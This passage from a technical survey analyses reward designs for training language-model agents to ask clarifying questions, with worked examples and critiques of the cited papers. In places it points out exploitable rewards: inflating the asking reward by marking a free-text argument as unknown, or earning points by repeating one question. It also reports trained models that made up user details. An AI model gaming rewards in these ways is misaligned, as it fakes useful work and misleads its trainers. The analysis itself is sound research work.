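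Grouping errors can also distort the reward. If the program mistakes formatting and out-of-date entries for one interpretation, the initial groups become 4 and 4, and the entropy falls from 1.5 bits to 1 before the model has asked a question. If it splits the four samples about duplicates into two pairs because they are worded differently, the entropy rises from 1.5 bits to 2. When the program makes either mistake only before or only after the user's reply, the error raises or lowers the question's reward.

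The model also has to generate more text at every turn. The samples taken after one reply can serve as the "before" samples for the next question, but a conversation with three questions still takes four sets, or 32 generations. Five conversations that start from the same request share the first set and take 128 generations in total. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) generates less text by having the agent rate the request from 0 to 1 at each step. A rating of 0 means that the request has exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. The rating adds a few tokens instead of eight generations, but it is only the model's own estimate.

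### A semantic reward for search

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, applied the procedure to a model that answers factual questions using a search engine. Their system, InfoReasoner, samples 12 answers from the question alone and 12 more with the retrieved documents added. A smaller language model trained to recognise entailment compares the answers in pairs. Two answers that imply each other belong to the same group, so "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one answer. InfoReasoner estimates each group's probability by adding up the probabilities of the answers in it.

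Grouping by links puts two answers together if any chain of matches connects them, so one false match can merge two large groups.

Hu and colleagues define the fall in semantic entropy, but they don't train on it, because it can also reward false confidence. Their training reward for a search is

r = log p(c\* | question and documents) − log p(c\* | question),

where c\* is the group that contains the correct answer. This is a likelihood gain for a meaning instead of an exact wording. (If none of the 12 samples is correct, the formula calls for the logarithm of zero, so a program has to substitute a small number, and that choice sets the size of the largest rewards.) The results therefore say little about how well a pure entropy reward would work.

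Two of their cases show how the reward differs from one based on the final answer. When asked who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard*, the model retrieved a page naming Samuel L. Jackson as one of the leads but then answered incorrectly. The search still earned 0.808. This case resembles the conversation in which the assistant asked for the right period and then misread the table. In the other case, the model was asked whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. Its search returned a song called "Instinct" and earned −0.915.

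They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer plus 0.6 times the average search reward. The smaller model averaged 0.346 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.299 when trained without the search reward. Part of that gain may be luck, because 0.6 was the best of six weights tested on those same benchmarks. With the other weights between 0.2 and 1, the average rose and fell irregularly between 0.304 and 0.327, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. All five weights above zero did better than zero, so the search reward probably helps, though perhaps by less than 0.047.

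The sampling and comparison took 226 of the 472 seconds in an average training step, so training took 1.9 times as long as it would have without them. Over 300 steps on eight processors, they added about 19 hours. They are needed only during training. On one benchmark, the finished model did better with two searches than the version trained only on final answers did with any number.

Hu and colleagues chose 12 samples because the average error, measured against an estimate from 64 samples, was then below 0.02. But they drew the smaller samples from those same 64 answers, so the test couldn't detect plausible answers missing from the 64. Factual questions also tend to have few plausible short answers. A request such as "clean this up" has more possible readings and would probably need more samples.

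### When a user supplies the evidence

Several things change if the evidence comes from a user instead of a search engine. One is that a reply such as "yes" or "the second one" means nothing without the clarifying question it answers. Hu and colleagues' formula combines the documents from each search with the original question, leaving out what earlier searches found. That is tolerable for an encyclopedia article, although their example shows its limits. To find where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed, the model needed one document that named the band and another that named its city. Together, the documents produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. With user replies, the program must score the whole conversation so far, so the wording of the clarifying questions can also shift the belief.

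The groups are also harder to define. Factual answers are short, and most pairs are clearly the same or different. Descriptions of an intent are longer, and whether two are equivalent can depend on what the assistant would do. "Remove duplicate customers" and "merge duplicate customers" are the same request if the duplicates are identical, but not if each row holds a different phone number. The probability of a text also falls with every token, so adding up the probabilities of texts gives less weight to interpretations that take longer to describe. Counting the samples in each group avoids this.

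Hu and colleagues allowed at most two searches per question during training and didn't penalize them, but clarifying questions tire users. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected improvement in the final action against the mental effort a question requires of the user. The method chooses at answer time whether to ask and requires no training. It matched or beat baselines tuned by hand for each setting on Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Its advantage was largest when questions carried a high penalty. A reward for narrowing intents doesn't account for the user's effort unless developers add a penalty for it.

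### Uncertainty about the details of an action

In some tasks, the list of candidate intents is available. For example, an assistant may book flights by calling a function whose definition lists its arguments and often their permitted values. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) calculates uncertainty from these definitions. An argument that already has a value has a certainty of 1. A missing argument has a certainty of 1/n if it has n possible values, or 0.0001 if its possible values are unlimited, as with free text. The certainty of the whole call is the product of its arguments' certainties.

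Suppose the user has given the route and date of a flight but hasn't chosen among the three cabins or said whether to add a bag. The certainty is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the user says "not business class", two cabins remain, and the certainty rises to 1/4. Because the formula treats all remaining combinations as equally likely, this rise corresponds to a fall in entropy from log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The calculation doesn't require sampling or grouping interpretations.

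Suri and colleagues say that this separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about what the model will predict. To do so, it makes the strong assumptions that a traveller who has flown economy fifty times is as likely to want business class as anyone else, and that the arguments are independent of each other. It also assigns a certainty of 1 to values the model made up, although Suri and colleagues warn that language models often invent missing arguments.

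Their agent uses the certainties at answer time to choose among questions. It scores each question by the expected increase in the certainty of the best candidate call, minus a penalty for returning to an argument it has already asked about. The agent acts when no question scores high enough. They tested it on ClarifyBench, their own set of 716 tasks with a simulated user. The table gives results for the ambiguous requests with GPT-4o as the underlying model. "Correct calls" is the share of function calls with the right arguments.

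| Method | Correct calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that can ask, with no further guidance | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Entropy over sampled solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Agent with the function definitions in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| Certainty over arguments | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The third agent, which only read the function definitions in its prompt, achieved most of the improvement in correct calls. The calculation added another four points and nearly halved the number of questions. It also required 54% fewer calls to the language model than the method that sampled solutions. The agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete.

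For training, Suri and colleagues use the same certainties to weight the reward. In each training example, the model decides once whether to call a function, ask a question, decline or answer directly. They give it up to 2 points for choosing the right type of action, then multiply these points by the certainty of the call if it makes one, or by 1 minus the certainty if it asks. In the flight example, correctly deciding to ask would earn 2 × 5/6 = 1.67 points, or 1 point if only the bag were undecided.

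No user replies during this training, so the reward depends on how much was uncertain before the question, not on what the question achieved. It can teach a model when to ask but can hardly teach it which question to choose. The certainty comes from a draft function call that the model writes along with its question, and an obvious exploit is to mark one more free-text argument as unknown. This brings the reward for asking close to the full 2 points, and the formula includes no check on whether the user had already supplied that argument.

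The gains are nonetheless large. On When2Call, a test of these four decisions, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model reached only 45.1% with ordinary GRPO. It isn't clear why the difference is so big, since the multiplier is never above 1 and can only reduce the reward for calls with gaps or questions about small gaps. Suri and colleagues trained each model three times and report the best run without the spread, so some of the difference may be chance. The training labels are also rough, because a program sorted the examples by keyword and recognised questions by their question marks, which polite refusals can also contain.

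### A reward for finding any hidden fact

A developer can avoid using probabilities by writing down what the user has left out and checking whether a question reveals any of it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for professional writing tasks in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*. They started from DOLOMITES, a collection of 519 task templates written by 266 professionals in 25 fields. The assistant sees the task's aim and input material, such as the curriculum for a mathematics lesson plan, but not the recommended procedure or the requirements for the finished document.

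When the assistant asks a question, the user simulator lists the sentences of the hidden text that it would use in its reply. The reward is 1 if it lists at least one sentence and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues considered scoring the finished document instead, but rejected this because the documents are long, comparison with a reference is unreliable, and good questions are too rare early in training.

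A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with PPO, could ask up to five questions per task. GPT-4o then wrote the document in every test, so differences in the results come from the questions. Another language model checked each document against a list of requirements.

| Who asks the questions | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|
| Qwen, trained with the reward | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, trained on questions from real meetings | 0.57 |
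| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.51 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, trained to imitate synthetic conversations | 0.47 |
| Qwen, trained to imitate synthetic conversations | 0.46 |

Imitation made both models slightly worse, while the reward improved Qwen by 0.15. The gain was larger in the humanities (from 0.45 to 0.71) and social science (from 0.65 to 0.83) than in technology (from 0.48 to 0.53). Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the more open-ended tasks in the first two fields.

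Such a simple reward probably works here because the hidden text includes the requirements for the document, and the checklist used for the final score is a condensed version of them. A question that uncovers those requirements is almost certain to improve the score. In the spreadsheet example, by contrast, the hidden text might include the customer's reason for wanting a clean list, and a question about that could earn the reward without changing what the assistant does.

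The reward is also very coarse. A question that draws out one trivial sentence earns as much as one that reveals every requirement, so the reward doesn't train the model to prefer the second. The formula also counts sentences the user has already revealed, so asking for the same fact five times would earn 5 points. Under the entropy measure, the repetitions would earn about zero. Removing each sentence from the hidden list once it has come up would fix this, and giving a point for each new sentence would make the reward a count of the sentences revealed.

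Across 30 pairs, three annotators preferred the trained model's questions to those of o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, in 62% of cases and disliked them in 20%. For outlines of the finished document, the figures were 50% and 22%. But the annotators were told to choose questions that would inspire new ideas in a brainstorming session over those that clarified details. For the mathematics lessons, one of the trained model's questions was how to create a flexible plan that adapts to the students' engagement. A teacher might find that stimulating, but it is close to what the teacher wanted the assistant to work out.

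## Rewards for making the true goal more likely

Likelihood gain requires only a text of the user's goal or of the correct answer. It doesn't need a list of possible intents, which most requests lack, unlike tasks where the options are the objects in a photograph or the arguments of a booking function.

### Scoring a text token by token

The training program places the goal's text after the conversation, as though the scorer had written it, and reads off the probability the scorer gave each token. This is called teacher forcing, because the scorer always sees the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones.

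Suppose a customer writes, "I need to change my delivery," and the hidden intent is "Deliver to the office on Friday." The assistant asks where the parcel should go, and the customer replies, "My office." The probabilities in the table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| to | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.5 |
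| office | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| on | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Friday | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of logarithms, nats | −7.13 | −4.93 |
| Average per token, nats | −1.19 | −0.82 |

The likelihood gain is 2.20 nats in total, or 0.37 per token, and all of it comes from "office". The other words either state something the assistant still doesn't know or are part of the phrasing.

To calculate the two columns, Deng and colleagues prompt the scorer twice to summarize the user's hidden profile and intent from the conversation so far, adding the question and the reply the second time. For each prompt, one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the goal's tokens. Scoring eight candidate questions from the same point therefore takes nine passes and no generated text. Hu and colleagues' method generated 24 answers to score one search.

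A long goal has more tokens for a reply to affect, so its total can change by much more. Dividing by length corrects for this. In a guessing game described below, where the researchers didn't divide, a single turn's raw score ranged from about −22 to 24.

Within a GRPO group, however, dividing by the goal's length makes almost no difference if the information reward is the only reward. All the attempts share one goal, so this division scales every reward by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The division by length matters when developers add the information reward to a reward on a fixed scale, such as 1 point for completing the task.

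### Keeping the best of ten conversations

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) used the probability of a known answer to select conversations for a model to imitate. They paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented people, including Zara, an astrophysicist who likes sailing. GPT-4 read each person's description and wrote a personalized "gold" response to the request. Mistral-7B, which couldn't see the description, then asked questions, and a larger model answered as the person.

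For each pair, they ran ten conversations of up to three turns and kept the one after which the original Mistral model gave the gold response the highest log-probability. They then trained the original model to imitate the questions in the selected conversations and a response that the latest model had written from each. They repeated this for three rounds, using the newly trained model to produce the next conversations.

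The method didn't need a score from before the conversation, because all ten conversations started from the same request and the same person. But it scores only whole conversations, so if the best of the ten contains a pointless question, the model learns to imitate that question too.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of test tasks. Better questions may account for little of this advantage. When the original model wrote its responses from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% after the third round. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the original model had never learned to use such conversations. If so, much of the trained model's advantage came from learning to use the replies to its questions.

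Two variations show why they also trained on responses. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. A model trained on GPT-4's gold responses made up details about the user, because those responses contained facts that had not come up in the conversation.

### A clarifier beside a customer-service agent

Deng and colleagues used the likelihood gain to reward individual questions. They worked with τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline by calling functions. They added a second model, the clarifier, which reads the conversation after each function call and either writes one question for the customer or decides that none is needed. The agent was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the clarifier had 1.7 billion parameters.

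The training data came from 500 retail conversations, split into 2,676 decision points. At each point, the clarifier wrote eight candidates, and a deliberately strict user simulator answered each question. The reward was the gain in the goal's average log-probability, or 0 for not asking. Each question was scored on its own reply, without playing out the rest of the conversation, so the clarifier never received an outcome reward. Kong and colleagues' models did badly when trained on an information reward alone, but those models also had to complete the task. This clarifier only asks questions, and an agent with fixed weights completes the task.

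The reward is accurate only if the goal's text is accurate. τ-Bench's descriptions include personality traits and computer formatting, so a language model rewrote them as plain sentences. In one published example, the original describes an office chair with a high back and no armrests, but the rewritten version contains the phrase "high-back to none" and doesn't mention armrests, so a useful question about armrests would earn little reward.

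The gain of 0.65 nats in the sneaker example is also hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the gift card number, but the same reply described the old sneakers as black, synthetic and size 6, and these details are in the goal's text too. The reply to the competing question didn't mention them, so the gain may partly reflect a more talkative customer.

They tested the clarifier on 115 new retail tasks and on 50 tasks from the airline domain, which was not part of its training. The average in the table weights the two domains equally.

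| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Average | Clarification turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the likelihood after the reply | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on likelihood gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The judge was a language model that ranked the eight questions by quality and relevance. Training on its scores helped on retail tasks but nearly halved the success rate on airline tasks. Training on likelihood gain gave the best average with the fewest questions.

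Clarifying questions had little room to improve results, because the agent succeeded on only 18.0% of tasks on average even when the simulated customer stated everything at the start. Most of its failures therefore had nothing to do with unclear requests. In one case, a customer asked for a cabin upgrade within a budget of $600, without saying whether this meant the upgrade or the whole ticket. The clarifier is consulted only after a function call, so it asked after the agent had already made the change, and a reward for learning the goal doesn't penalize that delay.

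Deng and colleagues then paired the same trained clarifier with four other agents. The table gives average success rates.

| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained 8B clarifier | Trained 1.7B clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% |

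The reported average rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, although the five figures in the last column average 27.0%. The strongest agents had more to gain from knowing what the customer wanted. With DeepSeek-V3.2, however, the larger untrained clarifier did just as well as the trained one. The benefit of training there was needing 0.7 clarification turns per task instead of 2.7.

### What 165 tasks can show

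The rise from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail is two more tasks out of 115, and the rise from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline is one or two tasks out of 50. Each figure is an average over three runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 2.6 points, so a gain of 2.4 points could easily be chance. Deng and colleagues also note that the agent did better on airline tasks with the clarifier (17.3%) than with the full request at the start (16%), a difference of less than one task, and suggest that receiving the details gradually prevents overload.

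The results across agents are more convincing. The trained clarifier raised the success rate in all ten combinations of agent and domain, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. But the ten results aren't independent, because they share one clarifier and the same 165 tasks. The average gain was much larger on airline (5.4 points) than on retail (1.4 points), although the clarifier had trained only on retail. The small number of airline tasks may explain some of that difference.

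Another group (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the clarifier in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, with an agent based on the same Qwen3-8B model and also on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 17.4% to 22.9%, a larger gain than in the original test. But their agent solved 18.0% of the airline tasks without help, compared with 14.3% in the original test. Differences in setup and luck can evidently change a result by as much as the clarifier does.

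### An ablation that should have changed nothing

Deng and colleagues trained one version on the likelihood of the true goal after the reply, without subtracting the likelihood before it. Its average success rate was 12.8%, compared with 17.8% with the subtraction, and they conclude that likelihood alone doesn't encourage informative questions well enough. However, the two rewards should be equivalent under group-relative training.

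The eight candidates in a group follow the same conversation, and the same scorer measures them against the same goal, so the log-probability before the question is a constant, c, for the whole group. If a candidate's gain is R, its log-probability after the reply is R + c. Using that log-probability as the reward instead of the gain adds c to every candidate's reward and to the group's average. The differences from the average and the standard deviation stay the same, so every candidate's advantage does too. STaR-GATE could omit the earlier score for the same reason.

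When the model doesn't ask a question, nothing is added to the conversation, so the log-probability should be c, which corresponds to a gain of 0. The table shows a made-up group of four in which c is −3.2. Its last column shows the error that would result if a program scored not asking as 0 but scored the questions by their log-probability after the reply.

| Candidate | Log-probability after | Gain | Advantage with either reward | Advantage if not asking scores 0 in the ablation |
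|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing detail | −2.6 | 0.6 | 1.59 | −0.29 |
| Asks for a minor detail | −3.0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | −0.59 |
| Doesn't ask | −3.2 | 0 | −0.65 | 1.70 |
| Asks for a confirmation | −3.3 | −0.1 | −1.03 | −0.82 |

With that mistake, silence would score higher than even the best question, so the clarifier should have almost stopped asking. Instead, the clarifier in this ablation took 2.4 turns per task, compared with 1.3 for the main version. Deng and colleagues don't state how they scored silence here, but a score that was too low would fit these results better, because it would push the clarifier to ask too much.

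The other possibility is that the gap is due to chance in training or testing. If two runs with equivalent rewards can end up five points apart, then a gain of 2.4 points over no clarifier is weak evidence about the reward. Repeating both runs with several random seeds and stating how silence was scored would show which explanation is right. Until then, the ablation gives no reason to think that the subtraction improves the questions.

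Subtracting the true goal's log-probability before the question matters when the questions being compared follow different conversations. Suppose one conversation has already established most of the goal and another has established almost nothing. The true goal would have a higher log-probability after the reply to a pointless question in the first conversation than after the reply to a good question in the second, and only the gain would show which question helped.

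### Progress towards a secret word

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions without a list of the possible words. After each reply, they calculated the probability the model assigned to the true word as the continuation of "Is the secret". The reward for each question was the increase in the logarithm of that probability, or zero if the probability fell. They also rewarded the model for finding the word and penalized it for each turn, for repeated questions and for badly formatted ones.

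Two preliminary experiments tested whether the measure was useful. In games that DeepSeek-V3.2 had played, the probability that Qwen3 models assigned to the true word rose faster when DeepSeek won. In the second experiment, models wrote eight questions at every turn and asked the one that would raise the probability of the true word most, and they won more often. Choosing questions this way requires knowing the word, so it can't be done in a real game, but the result suggests that the questions with the highest likelihood gain are worth asking.

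Training used 16 games with the same word and gave each question its own advantage. The fifth question in one game, for example, was compared with the fifth questions in the others. The baseline was ordinary GRPO, with a reward based only on the final result and the penalties. The table shows how often the models found the word in a test with 433 new words.

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
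| Imitation of good games | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, then outcome reward | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| The same, then outcome reward and likelihood gain | 24.8% | 33.7% |

(An appendix gives 35.7% for the larger model with likelihood gain.) Each model played every word eight times, so this test is far less noisy than the one with 165 customer-service tasks. Both trained models also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which found 14.4% of the words despite being many times larger. But the method with likelihood gain also gives each question separate credit, so some of the nine points may come from that alone.

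What the model learned from Twenty Questions carried over to other tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with likelihood gain beat the outcome-only model by 12.6 points at guessing a city, 28.5 points at solving a murder mystery with five suspects and 11.1 points at diagnosing a customer's problem. It also scored up to 15% higher on a task built from Andukuri and colleagues' invented people. The users in these tasks were all simulated, but the tasks differ enough from Twenty Questions to suggest that the model had learned more than how to guess words.

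The published examples illustrate the difference. The model trained with likelihood gain found the Indian city of Ujjain in nine questions by asking about temples and pilgrimage. The outcome-only model went through the Indian states one by one and needed 16. When a customer's car shook while idling, the first model identified a worn engine mount in ten questions, while the second spent most of its turns on the make of the car and failed. The simulated customer made the task harder by claiming at different points to own a Honda, a Toyota Corolla and a Toyota Camry.

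### Asking the user or checking the records

An agent should sometimes look information up instead of asking the user. If a passenger asks for a "later" flight, only the passenger knows whether that means later today or tomorrow. But the airline's records contain the ticket number and the free seats, so asking the passenger for them wastes a turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from τ-Bench and found that the missing information was on the company's side in 89.1% of cases.

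Their system, Prour, samples several interpretations of what the user wants, five in their calibration test, and estimates the probabilities of the agent's next action under each. It then calculates two quantities:

- doubt about the user = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)
- doubt about the facts = average of H(each distribution)

Suppose "later" is equally likely to mean "later today" or "tomorrow". If each meaning points to a different function call with certainty, each distribution over the next action has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit. All the uncertainty is about what the user means, so the agent should ask. If instead the agent is equally likely to change the ticket or refuse under either meaning, both distributions and their average have an entropy of 1 bit. Asking what "later" means wouldn't help, so the agent should check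 the ticket's conditions. The entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the separate distributions is the expected information gain about the next action from learning the user's goal. It is zero when all the goals lead to the same action, as with the four Annas who all worked in Leeds.

If the first quantity is above a threshold, Prour asks the user a question. If only the second is, it checks the records, and otherwise it acts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model writes both kinds of query and learns from the same likelihood gain, but the target depends on the kind of query. For a question to the user, the target is the text of the user's goal, as in Deng and colleagues' work. For a check, it is the next function call in a reference solution. A verifier answers the checks using functions that can read the records but not change them.

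| System, with Qwen3-8B as the agent | Average success | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | 22.9% | 23.6 |
| Prour, checks only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Prour, questions only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Prour with an untrained query writer | 22.5% | 27.5 |
| Prour | 28.2% | 21.3 |

In the table, routing and the extra models around the writer added 5.1 points to the agent's success rate when the writer was untrained, and training the writer on likelihood gain added another 5.7. Much of the second gain comes from the airline tasks, where the agent completed about four more tasks out of 50. With stronger agents, the trained writer's lead over an untrained 8-billion-parameter writer fell to 1 to 2 points, although this untrained writer was also larger than the one in the table.

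### Facts that matter only together

The choice between scoring the user's goal and scoring the correct answer also matters when two facts affect the answer only in combination.

Suppose a user asks, "Do I need a plug adapter for my trip?" The device has a British or French plug, and the user is going to Britain or France. All four combinations are equally likely, and the user needs an adapter if the two countries differ. In this conversation, the plug is British and the destination is France. The assistant also asks whether the suitcase is black or red, a detail that the description of the goal happens to mention.

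| Question | Gain on the goal, bits | Gain on the answer, bits |
|---|---|---|
| "What colour is your suitcase?" | 1 | 0 |
| "What kind of plug does it have?" | 1 | 0 |
| "Where are you going?" | 1 | 1 |

Scoring the answer rightly gives no credit for asking about the suitcase, but it also gives none for asking about the plug, because the assistant still considers "yes" and "no" equally likely after learning the plug type. The question about the destination then gets all the credit. If the assistant had asked about the destination first, the question about the plug would have got all the credit instead. Scoring the goal credits both useful questions, but it gives just as much credit for asking about the suitcase's colour.

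The problem comes from giving each question separate credit. The gains on the answer add up to the correct total of 1 bit over the whole conversation. Giving every question that total would credit the question about the plug, but also the one about the suitcase.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, take up this problem in medicine. Doctors diagnose appendicitis from several signs together, including a raised white blood cell count and tenderness in the lower right abdomen. One sign may barely change the diagnosis if the others are still unknown, so a score for that sign alone would undervalue it. Their remedy is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. It averages what a fact adds over every order in which the facts could arrive. For n facts, the value of fact f is

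φ(f) = Σ_S [v(S ∪ {f}) − v(S)] / [n × C(n − 1, |S|)],

where S runs over all sets of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size, and v(S) is the log-probability of the correct answer given the facts in S.

In the adapter example, the plug adds nothing if it comes before the destination and 1 bit if it comes after. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5 bits, the same as the destination's, and the suitcase gets 0. Neither column in the table divides the credit this way. The number of sets doubles with every additional fact, so Ding and colleagues estimate the values from random orders of the facts.

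Their reward loses some of this precision because it uses the softmax function to convert the Shapley values into positive weights that add up to 1. With values of 0.35 nats for the plug and the destination and 0 for the suitcase, the weights are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. The suitcase, a useless fact, still gets about 70% as much weight as a useful one, and even a fact that makes the correct answer less likely gets a positive weight. A question then earns the weights of the facts it adds to the model's written summary of the patient. Another language model judges which facts the question added.

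Models with up to 8 billion parameters were trained to question simulated patients and then answer multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model did without parts of the reward. The model trained on MedQA, a set of exam questions in English, but not on CMB, a Chinese set.

| Reward | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 55.6% | 45.5% |
| Facts counted equally | 54.6% | 42.7% |
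| No reward for facts | 54.4% | 40.8% |

On MedQA, the Shapley weights added 1.1 points (before rounding), less than the score's reported uncertainty of 1.3 points. The 2.8-point gain on CMB is more convincing. The softmax weights make it hard for the reward to favour jointly useful facts, so the small effects don't show that such facts are rare in medicine.

### When more than one answer is right

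A likelihood gain needs one target text, but many requests have several good answers. Suppose a user wants an idea for dinner and the reference answer is mushroom risotto. The assistant initially gives the risotto a probability of 0.2, other suitable dishes 0.2 in total and unsuitable ones 0.6. It asks what the family likes to eat, and the user replies that the family is vegetarian and the children love pasta. The probability of the risotto then falls to 0.15, while the total for other suitable dishes rises to 0.75.

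The question has raised the chance of suggesting something suitable from 0.4 to 0.9, but its likelihood gain is log₂ (0.15 / 0.2) = −0.42 bits. Training would therefore reward it less than a question that had no effect. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding progress towards a single reference may make a model's answers less varied, and that the model's probability may be a poor measure of belief in more subjective tasks.

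Using a reference response can also reward questions about the wrong details. GPT-4's gold response for Zara, who wanted to prepare for a job interview, compares unexpected interview questions to mysterious letters she has been receiving. Asking about her mail would make that response more likely without helping her prepare.

If the target is the goal, the assistant can serve it in several ways without losing reward. For example, "a vegetarian dinner that children will like" covers both the risotto and the pasta. The text is still only one of many ways to word the goal, but changing the wording matters less than changing the dish. A target such as Prour's next function call is more restrictive, because an agent can often look up either the order or the customer first, and the reference contains only one of these. Li, Zhang and colleagues say they don't assume that the reference action is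 the only valid one, but evidence that supports a different action earns no reward.

Adding up the probabilities of several acceptable answers would solve the dinner example, giving a gain of log₂ (0.9 / 0.4) = 1.17 bits. But someone then has to list the acceptable answers or recognise them among samples. Hu and colleagues recognised them among samples for short factual answers that meant the same thing. The risotto and the pasta differ in meaning, so a program could group them only if it could judge whether each dish suits this user.

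## Rewards for changing the agent's next action

Scoring against a single reference answer can penalize a useful question, as in the dinner example. Kong and colleagues avoid this problem with InfoPO (information-driven policy optimization), which works without a reference answer and rewards a question when the reply changes what the agent does next. If the assistant now suggests pasta but would probably have suggested steak without the reply, the question earns a reward, even if nobody has listed pasta as a correct answer.

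### Scoring the action the agent took

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes, "I need to cancel my order," and has two open orders, a lamp and a kettle. The agent asks which one, the customer replies, "The lamp," and the agent cancels it. The training program then calculates the reward for the question:

1. It takes the agent's next action exactly as the agent wrote it, here "Cancel the lamp".
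2. It scores the tokens of that action by teacher forcing, with the customer's reply in the conversation.
3. It replaces the reply with the text "No information found." and scores the same tokens again.
4. It subtracts the second log-probability of each token from the first and averages the differences.

The table uses invented probabilities and counts each word as one token.

| Token | Probability with the reply | Probability with the placeholder | Difference in logarithms, nats |
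|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| lamp | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Average | | | 0.37 |

The reward for the question is 0.37 nats. The reward is about zero if the agent would have done the same thing without the reply. For example, when all four Annas work in Leeds, the agent answers "Leeds" whichever Anna the user means. In this respect, the reward is closer to the value of information than information gain about the user's goal is.

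The "reply" can also be a search result, a database record or an error message, so the same calculation rewards useful look-ups. The last action of a conversation gets no information reward because no further action follows it. In one published programming conversation, the agent asked whether the data came as a flat dictionary or as nested lists of dictionaries, then wrote code to match the answer. Scoring that question didn't require the correct program or its tests. The tests still determine the outcome reward. InfoPO adds the information reward to it, giving the information reward more weight when the final results in a group barely differ.

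Averaging over tokens makes the reward depend on the length of the next action, which the agent chooses in each attempt. If the agent adds seven polite words to "Cancel the lamp", all equally likely with or without the reply, the reward falls from 0.37 to 0.11, although the reply had the same effect. Deng and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because its attempts all share one goal text.

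The calculation takes only two passes through the model for each batch of turns, with no extra conversations or generated text. Kong and colleagues report that training took about 1.63 times as long on average, compared with 1.9 times for Hu and colleagues' sampled answers.

### The average reward and the placeholder

Kong and colleagues prove two theorems about this reward. The first is that its average equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, given the conversation so far. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Expected information gain, for instance, is the mutual information between the reply and the user's intent.

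Write h for the conversation up to the reply, o for the reply, a for the next action and π for the agent's probabilities. The theorem compares the agent's behaviour after the actual reply with its behaviour averaged over all the replies it might have received:

π̄(a | h) = Σ_o P(o | h) π(a | h, o).

The average of log [π(a | h, o) / π̄(a | h)] over replies and actions is then the mutual information, by definition. The theorem uses the log-probability of the whole action, without dividing by its length. If the customer is equally likely to mean the lamp or the kettle, and the agent always cancels the one the customer names, π̄ gives each cancellation a probability of 0.5. The reward in every conversation is ln (1 / 0.5) = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which equals the information the reply reveals.

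The training program doesn't calculate π̄, however. It uses the agent's behaviour after "No information found." instead. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give the identity that shows what this substitution does. For any comparison distribution q,

average of log [π(a | h, o) / q(a)] = mutual information + KL(π̄ ‖ q),

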